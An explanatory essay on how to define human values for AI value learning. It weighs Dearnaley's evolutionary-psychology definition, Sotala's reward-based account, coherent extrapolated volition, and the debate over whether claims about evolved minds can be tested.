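# Can a scientific theory of why people value things define human values, and what would a theory of value errors require?

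## What a definition of human values is for

Value learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence (AI) in which the system learns what people value and acts on it, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. Daniel Dewey proposed the idea in 2011. *Value Learning*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that his agent would start with a pool of possible goals, use its experience to give each one a probability, and choose the actions that do best on average across the pool.

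Before such an agent can begin, it needs to know what its builders mean by "human values". Roger Dearnaley raises this question in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post of 23 December 2025. He imagines a future in which engineers have built AI systems that already want to serve people well. The systems propose to research human values and ask for a theoretical definition of those values.

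The definition has to come before the data because the record of what people do and say is so mixed. It contains generosity and love, but also cravings, slips of the finger, habits, flattery and things people did under orders. A learner must decide which of these count as evidence of value, and it cannot do so just by collecting more data of the same kind. Similarly, two surveyors with perfect instruments will disagree by thousands of metres about a mountain's height if one measures from sea level and the other from the mountain's foot. Dearnaley asks only for a definition of the target and a field of study to start from. The list of what people value would be the result of the research.

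Most published work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, does not define human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers from 2016 to 2024, which they collected by following citations of four influential ones. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values and 82% let preferences stand in for them, yet 90% treat values as measurable. These figures are rough, since paired readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value at all, which is weak after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, a review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), also found that researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets, and *What Do People Actually Want From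 AI?* (2026) observes that researchers rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly.

Some researchers leave the definition out on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Burns and colleagues assume there is "no need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. That may well be the right order of work, but it postpones the question. Dearnaley's scenario starts roughly where that of Burns and colleagues stops, with AI systems that are safe enough to do the research and now need a definition of what to look for.

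### Why choices are not enough

The obvious answer is that people's values are whatever their choices reveal, and economics has exact tools for developing this answer. A preference ordering ranks options so that, for any two, a person either prefers one or likes both equally. Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea, and tea to water. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers, say 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for water. The numbers 30, 5 and 0 would record the ranking just as well, so the sizes of the gaps between the numbers mean nothing yet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave them a meaning by considering choices among gambles. If Ana is indifferent between a certain cup of tea and a coin toss between coffee and water, then the utility of tea is exactly halfway between the utilities of coffee and water. If all her choices among gambles obey a few axioms of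 consistency, she acts as though she were maximising the expected value of a single utility function.

This procedure leaves out why Ana drinks coffee. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala (2016) describes preferences of this sort as black boxes that take in the state of the person and the world and produce a decision, with whatever happens in between ignored. He grants that this approach has worked well for economists, since it lets them model behaviour from observed choices alone. But he objects that it fails as a definition of value, and a children's game illustrates how.

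The game comes from Carlson, Davis and Leach (2005), who in *Less Is More* adapted for preschoolers a task that researchers had used with chimpanzees. A child sees two candies in one place and five in another, and has to point at the two in order to receive the five. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five, Sotala reports, even though they understand that this will leave them with less. Now fit a utility function to the pointing. The child had two actions available, one leading to five candies and the other to two, and took the one leading to two. At face value, then,

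u(two candies) > u(five candies),

and a machine that had learned this function and wished to please the child would see to it that the child got fewer sweets.

The details of the study are evidence against the face-value reading that the children preferred two candies to five. Among the 101 children in the first experiment, success correlated with age, verbal ability and other measures of executive function, the capacity to control one's own thought and action. A second experiment, with 128 children, replaced the real candies with symbols, and the three-year-olds did significantly better. A preference for two candies over five would not obviously weaken when symbols replace the candies. More plausibly, the symbols made it easier to hold back from pointing at the more enticing reward, an interpretation that *Time pressure increases children's aversion to advantageous inequity*, a later study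 of fairness in children, also reports. As Sotala notes, the researchers did not report how the children felt about losing again and again, so his claim that they wanted the five rests partly on common sense.

A defender of utility functions can answer that the function need not be fitted to raw choices. The model can include a planner, which is the biased process that turns what a person wants into what the person does. On this account, the child wants five candies and points at the larger pile because of a bias in the planner. This is a good answer, but it gives up the idea that choices alone reveal values. Someone now has to decide how much of the behaviour comes from the child's wants and how much from the planner, and the pointing looks the same either way.

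Reasons also matter when the world changes. American law once gave landowners control of the space above their land to "an indefinite extent, upwards", which became a problem once there were aeroplanes. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and a new kind of travel became possible. That judgement depends on knowing what landowners wanted the air for, which a ranking of unlimited ownership above limited ownership does not record. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same objection to preference orderings in general, which place A above B and B above C without recording why someone holds those preferences.

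### What Dearnaley asks of a scientific definition

Dearnaley wants a definition of human values that rests on a well-established scientific theory. He wants the theory to identify what people value, explain why they value it, and ideally supply what he calls a "theory of errors", an account of when and why people can be wrong in what they value.

Some definitions of values meet the opening demand but go no further. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts a definition of values as "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour", and gives each value a function that scores things in a given domain by how well they accord with it. A route to work, for example, might score high on safety and low on speed. This is clear enough for a machine to use, but it leaves open where the guiding concepts came from and what it would mean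 for a person to follow the wrong ones.

The case for a theory of value errors requires only that people sometimes value things in ways they would do well to correct, which few would deny. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper that opposes aligning AI to aggregated preferences, makes the larger empirical claim that human preferences, even when coherent, frequently push societies towards dysfunction. It proposes a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness beneath whatever people happen to prefer. This floor lets one call some preferences bad, but it sits outside those preferences by design, whereas Dearnaley hopes to derive the account of error from the same theory that explains the values.

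The demands involve different kinds of claims. "Most people in this town value thrift" is a descriptive claim, about what is so, and a survey could refute it. A survey could not settle "Thrift is worth valuing", which is a normative claim, about what ought to be so. What people value and why they value it are descriptive matters. It is much less clear whether a theory can call a valuation mistaken and remain purely descriptive.

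### The concepts behind the candidate theories

Scientific explanations of value borrow from biology and from the study of learning. A biologist may explain the liking for sweet things as an adaptation, a trait that exists because it helped ancestors leave descendants. Sweetness marked the fruit that was worth eating. Biologists measure that help as inclusive fitness, which Sotala describes as a trait's effect on the production and survival of direct and related offspring. A trait that leads a childless aunt to feed her sister's children can therefore increase inclusive fitness. People don't eat fruit in order to increase their inclusive fitness, though. Sotala points out that organisms cannot observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness, so they cannot pursue it directly.

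What an organism can detect is reward, the brain's immediate signal that something is good or bad. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research that studies how an agent learns from such signals, distinguishes reward from the value function, an estimate of the future reward to be expected from a situation. For a hungry man on his way to a bakery, the first bite of bread brings reward. The bakery door brings none, but it ranks high in his value function because bread reliably follows. In symbols,

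V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where V(s) is the value of situation s, the r's are the rewards that come after it if he acts in his usual way, E is the expected (average) total, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Value" is a technical term here. That it has much to do with what people mean when they say that they value honesty is a hypothesis, and anyone who defines human values this way has to argue for it.

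Both evolution and learning fit a creature to particular conditions, and conditions change. A program that learned to recognise cats from daylight photographs is out of distribution when it has to find them at night, because it is operating in conditions unlike those that formed it. A person whose liking for sweetness evolved when sugar was scarce is also out of distribution in a supermarket. Dearnaley gives being out of distribution as his leading example of when people might be wrong, and he expects it to become more common in a society with access to AI.

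Being wrong can mean holding a false belief about the facts or making a value error, which is a valuation that is mistaken by some stated standard. Suppose a woman buys a sugary drink every day because she believes it is healthy. If she learns what is in it, she stops buying it, but she cares about her health as much as before. Her brother knows what is in the drink and what it is likely to do to him, and he still ranks the taste above twenty more years of good health. If he is mistaken, he is making a value error. Dearnaley's examples do not separate the two kinds of mistake. In consecutive sentences, he compares the same mistake to seeking water in a mirage and to eating oneself into diabetes. But a thirsty traveller who learns that the lake is a mirage stops heading for it, while many people who know about diabetes keep eating sugar.

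The words "by some stated standard" matter because a response can be an error by one standard and not by another. *Evolutionary Psychology*, another LessWrong reference entry, describes a man in a bar who is attracted to a woman's clear complexion. Among his ancestors, a clear complexion was a cue of fertility. This woman's complexion comes from makeup, which does not bother him. His response has misfired relative to the biological function of the attraction, but there may be nothing to correct by the standard of his own reflection.

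### A yardstick

Sotala proposes eight criteria for judging a definition of human values. Four concern whether the definition is correct. The other four concern whether it is useful to a value learner, since a correct definition could still be too cumbersome to yield the right answers in practice.

| | Criterion | What a definition must do |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Psychological realism | Fit what is known of human values and, at a minimum, predict the behaviour of most typical people |
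| | Individual variation | Cover the full range of human psychology, including Western and non-Western, autistic and non-autistic people |
| | Testability | Make predictions specific enough to check |
| | Integration | Fit with neighbouring fields such as neuroscience, sociology and behavioural economics |
| Usefulness | Exhaustiveness | Represent even abstract and idiosyncratic values, such as one person's particular idea of autonomy |
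| | Inner conflict | Represent people at odds with themselves, such as an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it |
| | Change | Predict how values will shift, so that an AI can warn of likely regret and does not lock in today's values |
| | Generalisation | Carry existing values over to new circumstances, as with the landowners and the aeroplanes |

Sotala added this evaluation after a reviewer pointed out that his paper lacked one, and in applying it he concedes that his own definition is too unspecific to make novel predictions. None of the eight criteria requires a definition to identify when a valuation is mistaken. The criteria on inner conflict and change come closest, because an addict, or someone who will regret a choice next year, may be making a mistake. But a definition could model the struggle and the regret perfectly without settling which side is right. Dearnaley's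 demand for a theory of errors must therefore be added as a separate test.

There are four competing answers to the AI's question. Dearnaley defends the evolutionary view that human values are adaptations people inherit from their ancestors. Sotala represents the brain-based view that values are products of reward and learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idealising view its best-known form in 2004 with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which defines the target as what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Sceptics doubt that there is any settled set of values to define.

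## The evolutionary view that values are inherited adaptations

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley defines human values as the evolved adaptations that govern which outcomes people prefer. He takes this definition from evolutionary psychology, which explains how people think and act by asking what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. His premise is that evolution shapes animals' behaviour, including their social behaviour, as thoroughly as it shapes their bodies, so it also shaped what people want.

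Dearnaley's examples include flowers, seashores, temperatures of about 75°F (24°C), truth, honesty and a certain amount of freedom. In each case the value is the preference itself, whatever ancestral benefit explains it. He presumes that people like flowers because flowers once marked good places to gather food, but he says in a comment under the post that the reason to put flowers in a city is simply that people like them. An AI that followed his definition would plant flowers even where nobody gathers food, and it would not try to maximise anyone's number of descendants.

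Some of these adaptations serve the individual and close relatives, such as, in Dearnaley's example, wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let unrelated people live together, such as accepting that nearly all of that money belongs to someone else and that society will punish a thief. Researchers in evolutionary moral psychology, a branch of the field, study these compromises and the moral intuitions that go with them. They treat these intuitions as facts about a species and do not ask whether the intuitions are correct.

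The intuition of fairness also gives Dearnaley his answer to the question of whose values count. Several primates that live in groups larger than close kin show a sense of fairness, and he takes the underlying bargain to be that every member of the group matters. In a society that trades across the whole globe, he concludes, the group is all of humanity and, to some extent, its dogs and cats. (He excludes well-aligned AI systems, which on his view are tools with no evolved interests of their own.)

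An inherited value need not be present at birth or identical in everyone. Dearnaley says people readily recognise snakes but learn, quickly, from those around them which species to fear. He allows that some moral values may work in a similar way. If growing up in a society under threat reliably made people care more about group cohesion, that tendency might itself be an adaptation, and the definition of human values would then include the rule that danger in youth increases the weight people give to cohesion. He leaves open what an AI should do if, say, 2–4% of people turned out to carry gene variants that gave them different values from everyone else.

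The same theory is meant to supply the account of error that Dearnaley asked for. He argues that human values fit the life of hunter-gatherers in Africa well but imperfectly, fit farming less well, and fit industrial society worse still, because people have had less and less time to evolve as social change has sped up. This is evolutionary mismatch, in which an inherited trait that served ancestors well serves their descendants badly because the environment has changed. His standard example is a love of sugar and fat. The theory thus gives an AI some idea of where to look for errors in human values.

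### A ranking with gaps

The utility function for Ana's drinks ranked every pair of options. Dearnaley doubts that moral intuitions do this for the outcomes an AI might bring about. He thinks they supply only an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Nearly everyone ranks the survival of humanity above its extinction. But societies differ over how much individual freedom to give up for cohesion, and Dearnaley does not think shared intuitions pick out one right answer.

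Let A be a free society, B a cohesive society and C human extinction, and write x ≻ y for "x ranks above y". Suppose that shared intuitions supply two rankings,

A ≻ C and B ≻ C,

and no ranking of A against B. A utility function U is compatible with this partial ordering if it preserves every ranking in it:

if x ≻ y, then U(x) > U(y).

On Dearnaley's account, an AI that uses a utility function to rank outcomes should have one that is compatible in this sense.

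| U(A), U(B), U(C) | Free society above extinction? | Cohesive society above extinction? | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 3, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | No | No | No |

An AI with the scores (3, 2, 0) would work towards a free society and an AI with (2, 3, 0) towards a cohesive one, and both would count as aligned.

Two options can be unranked without being equal in value. If A and B were equal, any small improvement to A, such as slightly better weather, would put it ahead of B. But slightly better weather is unlikely to settle the choice for someone who cannot decide between freedom and cohesion.

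The number of compatible rankings grows quickly. Ten kinds of society, all ranked above extinction but not against one another, can be put in strict order in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, all of them compatible. Dearnaley sees this as room for choice. He expects a flexible species to form societies that suit their circumstances, so he would not want the theory to pick one optimum for all. A commenter objects that an account of what is good should at least allow people to reach a decision, and that politics divides people about evenly over values they cannot each pursue separately. The objection is partly fair. The partial ordering rules out catastrophes, but a country choosing between A and B will need some other way to decide.

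There is also a problem with risk, which the example can bring out. The scores (100, 1, 0) preserve both rankings, so they are compatible too. Now offer an AI with these scores a choice between a cohesive society for certain and a coin toss between a free society and extinction. The certain option is worth 1 to it. The coin toss is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50,

so it takes the toss, with an even chance of killing everyone. An AI with the scores (3, 2, 0) would refuse, because it values the toss at 1.5 and the certain option at 2.

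Dearnaley would certainly not want the first AI. He says his framework requires taking extinction risk very seriously, and he suggests making survival a hard constraint. But compatibility with a ranking of certain outcomes does not impose that constraint, because the ranking fixes only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. The natural fix is to let the partial ordering rank gambles as well. If people rank a cohesive society for certain above the coin toss, then a compatible function must satisfy U(B) > ½U(A) + ½U(C), which excludes (100, 1, 0). Most people surely have that intuition about a coin toss, but it is much less clear that they share one about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

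### What Dearnaley leaves to reflection

Dearnaley does not claim that evolutionary psychology can supply an accurate list of human values today. He grants that "quite a lot" of the field might be "plausible just-so-hypotheses", meaning stories about the past that are easier to invent than to test. His own explanation of why people like flowers could be one of them. To get from his definition to an accurate list, people and their AI systems would have to more or less complete the science of human evolutionary psychology, and probably neurology and psychology too. He still thinks completing this work is more tractable than settling moral philosophy.

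A definition can be useful before anyone knows exactly what it refers to. People could have defined water as whatever fills the lakes and rivers, and chemists could have studied it, long before anyone had heard of H₂O. But the definition would have worked badly if the lakes had turned out to contain several unrelated liquids. Dearnaley's definition likewise depends on finding that most of the things people call values are adaptations.

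Dearnaley concedes more about values that no longer suit their environment. He imagines the AI systems asking what to do about people who love sugar and fat and get diabetes and heart attacks as a result. The systems could respect the values people have, the values people would have if they had fully evolved for modern life, or some compromise, or they could invent better drugs for controlling appetite. Dearnaley says that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer this question". It makes its best predictions about populations in equilibrium, which modern humanity is not.

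Dearnaley observes that societies already let people do as they like when little is at stake, and use warning labels, nagging and shame when more is at stake. He says most people want some of this help, because they like sugar but also want to stay alive. He would therefore have the AI systems first look for an easy fix and, failing that, discuss with people what they would want under the idealised conditions of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He adds being "more evolved" to those conditions, and would perhaps limit how far the idealisation goes.

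One commenter replied that Dearnaley's proposal continues CEV rather than replacing it. Under CEV, an AI would extrapolate human values, but CEV doesn't specify how to identify them. Dearnaley identifies them through evolution and then extrapolates them too. He largely accepts the point and admits that his subtitle, which calls the proposal an alternative to CEV, oversimplified. But he insists on two differences. First, he thinks the willingness to reflect on and change one's values is itself a human adaptation, so CEV becomes one part of the evolutionary account. Second, he thinks evolutionary psychology gives researchers a much firmer definition to start from, and that reflection plays a role mainly when people find that an evolved value has become maladaptive.

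How much the second difference matters depends on how often evolved values go wrong. If they rarely do, the evolutionary definition settles most questions and reflection handles the exceptions. But Dearnaley expects people to face unfamiliar conditions more and more often as AI spreads. Reflection would then decide a growing share of the important cases, and the proposal would come closer to CEV with an evolutionary starting point.

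### Loyalty to the tribe

Another objection in the comments is that evolution may have given people values that few readers would want an AI to serve. The commenter calls concern for all of humanity "a late and strange development" and writes that anyone who derives values from evolutionary psychology is likely to end up with tribalism. Dearnaley agrees that this was true on the savannah. But in a world of eight billion people, some of them in nuclear-armed alliances, he thinks an intelligent person should define the tribe as roughly the whole species and its pets. He says the human tendency to assume that a tribe is small has been maladaptive for millennia. The commenter answers that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other now.

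Dearnaley's reply depends on small-group loyalty being biologically maladaptive, which he does not show. Suppose that in a population of a million, each person who favours their own side gains one unit of help from it and causes ten units of harm, spread evenly over everyone. Each partisan bears only 0.00001 units of the harm they cause, so they come out ahead. If everybody does this, everybody is nine units worse off than if nobody did, yet no one gains by stopping. Tribalism can therefore be disastrous for a population while remaining advantageous for each tribalist. Dearnaley makes a similar point about beavers, whose dam-building was selected because it benefits the builder's family, not the species.

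Even if small-group loyalty has become maladaptive, it may still be a human value on Dearnaley's definition. An adaptation is a trait with a certain history, and it remains one after it stops being useful. Stephen Downes gives the example of the vestigial eyes of cave animals in *Evolutionary Psychology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If human values are adaptations and tribal loyalty is an adaptation about outcomes, then it counts as a human value. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) give some support for the idea that it is an adaptation. In *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, they include "ingroup-outgroup" and "enemy" among the concepts they believe evolution built into the mind, and they think an evolved psychology of alliances helps explain racism. Having the concept of an enemy is not the same as preferring to harm one, but it makes Dearnaley's task harder. He has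 to call on reflection to overrule that preference, so the concern for all humanity comes from the part of his proposal that resembles CEV.

He could also defend his view by pointing to his comments, where he says that he means the values on which people generally agree. In a war between Athens and Sparta, for example, an Athenian ranks victory for Athens first, then a fair peace, then victory for Sparta, and last the destruction of both cities. A Spartan's ranking is the same with the victories swapped. If the partial ordering contains only the rankings they share, it places neither side's victory above the other's, and tribalism appears to be excluded. But it does not place the fair peace first either, because each side prefers its own victory. Athens and Sparta agree only that each of these three outcomes is better than mutual destruction.

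By Dearnaley's own account, the human sense of fairness evolved to regulate dealings within a tribe or between allied ones, which weakens the argument he could make that sharing it favours peace. But an evolved disposition can stay fixed while the people it applies to change, which may help him. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) point out in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* that people around the world tend not to be attracted to those they grew up with, but who grows up together is different on a kibbutz and in a small family. If loyalty works like this, experience could teach people to count all of humanity as their own group, or only their nation or their sect. The evolutionary account would therefore leave concern for everyone possible without giving an AI a reason to prefer it.

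### Testing claims about ancestral minds

All of this assumes that researchers can identify which preferences are adaptations. The philosopher Subrena Smith argues in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) that they cannot. To explain a present-day mental mechanism as an adaptation, they would have to show that it corresponds to a mechanism that natural selection favoured in ancestral humans, descends from that mechanism, and has kept the same function. Smith calls this the matching problem, and she concludes that evolutionary psychology, as its practitioners now understand it, is impossible.

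To establish that the love of flowers is an inherited adaptation, researchers would have to show that ancient people had a mechanism that made them like flowers, that selection favoured it because it led them to food, and that modern people like flowers because they inherited it. Finding that ancient and modern people both liked flowers would not be enough, because both might have learned to, for instance by growing up enjoying the places where flowers grow. In her own summary of the argument, *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (ProSocial World, 2020), Smith warns that similar experiences can produce similar minds without any inherited mechanism for the trait in question.

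Evolutionary psychologists sometimes try to get round the lack of evidence by reasoning from the problems that ancestors faced. For example, they argue that because predators ate people, selection must have produced a mechanism for evading predators. Smith objects that one can describe the same problem as broadly or as narrowly as one likes. Evading predators could be one task or many, such as spotting snakes, climbing trees and keeping quiet at night. If nothing settles how many problems there were, researchers can't determine how many mechanisms to look for, or which ancient one to match with which modern one. Saying that two behaviours are the same because they have the same function doesn't help either. A researcher who identifies modern jealousy with ancient jealousy on the grounds that both evolved to guard a mate has assumed the evolutionary explanation they were supposed to establish.

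Biologists solve such problems for other traits with fossils, experiments, comparisons between species and mathematical models of which traits would have been advantageous. Smith argues that these methods mostly fail for the human mind. Thoughts leave no clear fossils, and the experiments would usually be unethical or impossible. Humans have no very close living relatives, and the relevant behaviour varies considerably among the closest ones.

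The best reply to Smith uses one of her own examples. She accepts that blinking when something touches the eye is an adaptation for protecting it, partly because all mammals do it, and birds do too. In ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?*, Edward Hagen points out that she relies on this comparison between species without any direct evidence of genes for blinking. Researchers have made similar comparisons for spatial memory, disease avoidance, maternal care and helpful behaviour. Hagen also rejects the demand for direct proof of each step. Scientists ordinarily accept the hypothesis that best explains the evidence as a whole, and on his view every extra requirement gives them another way to show that a hypothesis is false.

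Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, makes a similar argument in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020). He thinks that Smith's standard is so strict that no study could meet it, and that comparisons with other primates and tests on living people can raise or lower confidence in a hypothesis. But he also says that a lot of the field consists of untestable storytelling, often with small samples and strong confirmation bias. Smith accepts that evolution must play some part in explaining human psychology, but she criticises the specific programme of matching modern mechanisms to ancient ones.

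Hagen's reply shows that "impossible" is too strong, but it helps some of Dearnaley's values more than others. Parental care and fairness have counterparts in other primates, while honesty and political freedom, at least as people understand them, have no obvious ones. Hagen concedes that traits unique to humans "present difficulties" and gives language as an example. Some researchers regard it as an adaptation and others as a by-product of more general abilities. Rare mutations in a gene called FOXP2 disrupt language, and DNA regulating the gene shows signs of unusually fast evolution in the human line, but Hagen calls such evidence suggestive at best. Scientists still disagree about language even though it is universal and has an intricate structure they can study in detail, so they are a long way from settling whether honesty is an adaptation.

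The matching problem also affects the theory of errors, because nobody can say that a mechanism is misfiring without knowing what it evolved to do. Maung (2024), in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, compares heart failure with depression. Fossils show that ancient vertebrates had hearts like those of living ones, their many descendants have hearts that contract, and models show why some ways of contracting pump blood more efficiently. Doctors therefore have good grounds for saying that a failing heart is not doing what hearts evolved to do. Depression has at least three incompatible evolutionary explanations. In the first, depression is a breakdown in the mechanism that regulates sadness after a loss. In the second, low mood once kept foragers from abandoning a project too soon, but it is a poor guide to modern careers. In the third, depression still helps people concentrate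 on a difficult problem until they solve it.

An AI that accepted either of the first two accounts would look for an error to correct, but if the last account is right, that correction might do harm. Maung argues that the evidence needed to decide between such hypotheses is often permanently unavailable. Hagen's point about the best explanation has some force here too, since researchers can at least test whether low mood helps people solve problems today. It is harder to see how they could establish what low mood did for foragers a hundred thousand years ago.

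Finding a preference in many cultures does not show that it is an adaptation, although evolutionary psychologists have relied heavily on such evidence. A well-known hypothesis is that men evolved to prefer women whose waist measures about 0.7 times their hips, because this ratio signals fertility. To test it, researchers asked men to rank drawings of women. Downes notes that other studies have produced conflicting results. But even if men everywhere gave the same answers, he argues, this would show only that the preference is widespread, not that it arose through a particular history of selection. He reports a broad, though incomplete, consensus among philosophers of biology that evolutionary psychology is "deeply flawed". Most of these critics accept applying evolution to the human mind but object to how evolutionary psychology does it.

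Nettle and Scott-Phillips think that the dispute rests partly on a misunderstanding. They say that critics such as Smith think evolutionary psychologists are trying to explain behaviour, when they are really trying to work out how present-day mental mechanisms operate. Researchers consider what a mechanism might be for in order to form hypotheses, which they then test on living people. This requires only very safe assumptions about the past, such as that there were predators, food plants and social relationships. Nettle and Scott-Phillips add that nearly all psychologists assume that mental processes have functions, and that these functions ultimately come from natural selection. On this view, evolutionary psychology is much less unusual than its supporters or critics suppose.

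This is a good defence of the science, but Dearnaley cannot fully rely on it. A psychologist may get a useful hypothesis from a mistaken story about the Stone Age, and if the hypothesis survives testing, the mistake does little harm. Dearnaley, however, defines a value as an adaptation, so he needs the evolutionary history to be true. If people like flowers for some reason other than the one he suggests, and the liking is not an adaptation, then by his definition it is not a human value.

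Nettle and Scott-Phillips describe evolutionary psychology as a framework for producing and improving theories, so it does not provide the single theory he wanted either. They note that two researchers can accept all of its principles and still disagree about a particular mechanism. For instance, they reject the simple account of his favourite example, in which people have an unregulated appetite for sugar and fat. They point out that people do have mechanisms that regulate sugar intake, and that obesity in the West is concentrated among the poor.

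Tooby and Cosmides make a more ambitious case, arguing against the view that the mind is close to a blank slate, with general powers of learning that absorb almost all of their content from the surrounding culture. They argue that such a mind could not have solved the problems of finding food, choosing mates and raising children. The mind had to come with a great deal of specific content, which they suggest may include thousands of built-in concepts. They also expect evolved mechanisms to respond to local conditions, so their view is consistent with differences between cultures. They say that tests regularly refute the blank-slate view, though they cite mainly work from their own school. They also describe the field as in its infancy, and say the wider reform of the human sciences they think it requires may take the rest of the century.

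If the mind is not a blank slate, then some of what people want has specific evolved roots, but it does not follow that any given value does. Reading is the standard cautionary example. People learn to read by putting evolved abilities such as vision and language to a new use. But reading is complex and useful, and in a world where everyone could read and nobody remembered a time when people could not, it might easily be mistaken for an adaptation. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that societies also teach the ability to understand other people's thoughts. Nettle and Scott-Phillips describe her disagreement with Tooby and Cosmides as one about which abilities are learned, like reading, and which evolved, like vision.

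One group of theorists holds that people evolved a general tendency to learn from those around them, for example by copying the majority or the successful. In their view, this tendency helps people leave descendants on the whole, but it can also spread behaviour that does not, such as altruism. If kindness to strangers spread in this way, it is not an adaptation, and Dearnaley's definition excludes it. He could widen the definition to include whatever people acquire through evolved ways of learning. But it would then cover nearly everything any society has taught its children to want, including cruelty, and the explanation of human values would depend on how individual brains learn rather than on the history of the species.

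## The brain-based view that values are products of reward and learning

If people learn many of their values, a theory of values should explain how that learning works. Brain-based theories give evolution a smaller role than Dearnaley does. In these theories, evolution built a system that makes some experiences rewarding and others painful, and each person's values then develop through experience. For example, someone can come to love chess even if none of their ancestors played it. Winning, praise and a few absorbing games could be enough for an ordinary reward system to make them value it.

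This research is easier than reconstructing ancestral minds because researchers can watch a rat learn in a laboratory. The disadvantage is that an account of how a brain came to value something does not by itself imply that the brain got anything wrong, whereas Dearnaley could say that a preference misfires when it no longer does what it evolved to do. Each brain-based theory therefore needs its own standard for counting a valuation as mistaken.

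### How evolution can shape rewards

Sotala borrows a formal account of how evolution shapes rewards from work that Singh and colleagues published in 2009 and 2010. An agent lives in an environment drawn at random from some range of environments. Its reward function, r, turns what it observes into rewards, and it learns to collect as much reward as it can. Its life produces a history, h, and a fitness function, F, gives that history a score, such as the number of surviving offspring. The agent never sees the score. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness across the whole range of environments:

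r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)].

Suppose that red berries are nourishing on some islands and poisonous on others. A bird that finds redness rewarding leaves four offspring on a nourishing island and none on a poisonous one. A bird that finds only a full stomach rewarding eats more cautiously and leaves three offspring on either. If the two kinds of island are equally common, birds that find redness rewarding leave two offspring on average, and selection favors the cautious birds. If nine islands in ten are nourishing, they leave 3.6 on average, and selection favors them instead. Birds on the poisonous islands will then find the berries rewarding and eat them, even though their reward function is optimal for the range of islands as a whole.

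Rewarding a behaviour can also be useful long before the behaviour increases fitness. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that could move and act from the start but could not increase their fitness until the second half of their lives. The optimal reward function made the young agents enjoy simple behaviours that they would later need as steps in more complex ones. Agents that did not play in this way when young had to learn the whole sequence as adults. Sotala uses the result to explain why people enjoy play and exploration for their own sake. The simulation shows only that selection could favour such rewards, but the result does not depend on anyone playing in order to get something else.

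### Sotala's concepts that carry feeling

What a person finds rewarding can differ from what they value. A boy may find his grandmother's soup rewarding, but as an adult he is more likely to value family. Sotala uses concepts to connect rewards to values. Suppose that eating the soup is s₁, and that four other situations, s₂ to s₅, each lead to it in one step, such as standing at her door or hearing her call from the kitchen. These situations look and sound different, but the boy's brain would benefit from grouping them because they lead to the same reward.

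Some artificial learners organise their internal representations by value. In 2015, DeepMind's game-playing agent performed about as well as a professional games tester across 49 Atari games. Researchers who examined its internal representation of Space Invaders found that screens with similar values lay close together, even some that looked quite different. Screens that looked alike but differed in value lay further apart. This does not show that brains organise their representations in the same way.

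Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that a person abstracts from situations in which they were rewarded and comes to value for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function in affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries. On this account, the boy's concept of family feels warm because it summarises many situations that went well.

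If affect does this job, it should spread from a rewarding or painful event to whatever tends to come before it, as value does in reinforcement learning. Sotala gives the example of a man who is afraid of snakes and turns down a trip to the zoo. He may become anxious about any situation where someone might invite him to a zoo, and then about whatever might lead to that situation. Affect should also depend on the state of the body, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste and avoid it. In an experiment by Tindell and colleagues (2009), rats deprived of salt began to want and like it, and they wanted it before they had tasted it while deprived. They could not have learned from experience that salt had become pleasant, so their brains must have recalculated its value.

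The evidence about people is less direct. One study found that the feelings high-school students attached to images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in them. A survey of American adults found that feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it, but so did respondents' general worldview, independently of those feelings. The survey result is consistent with feelings influencing support, but it also suggests that feelings about a thing are not the only influence on whether people favour or oppose it.

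The brain has separate processes for "wanting" and "liking", which creates another difficulty for Sotala. Kent Berridge, the neuroscientist who drew the distinction, compares wanting to appetite or craving, and liking to finding food palatable. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other, so a person can strongly want something and get no pleasure from it. If the value function guides action, wanting seems to be at least part of it, but Sotala builds his definition mainly on liking. He says the values that truly matter to people seem closer to what they enjoy than to compulsions they would rather not have, and he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

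The conjecture is reasonable, but neuroscience does not establish it, because the experiments distinguish two processes in the brain without showing which one matters more. Sotala chooses between them by asking what people would care about on reflection, so his definition of value includes a standard of error.

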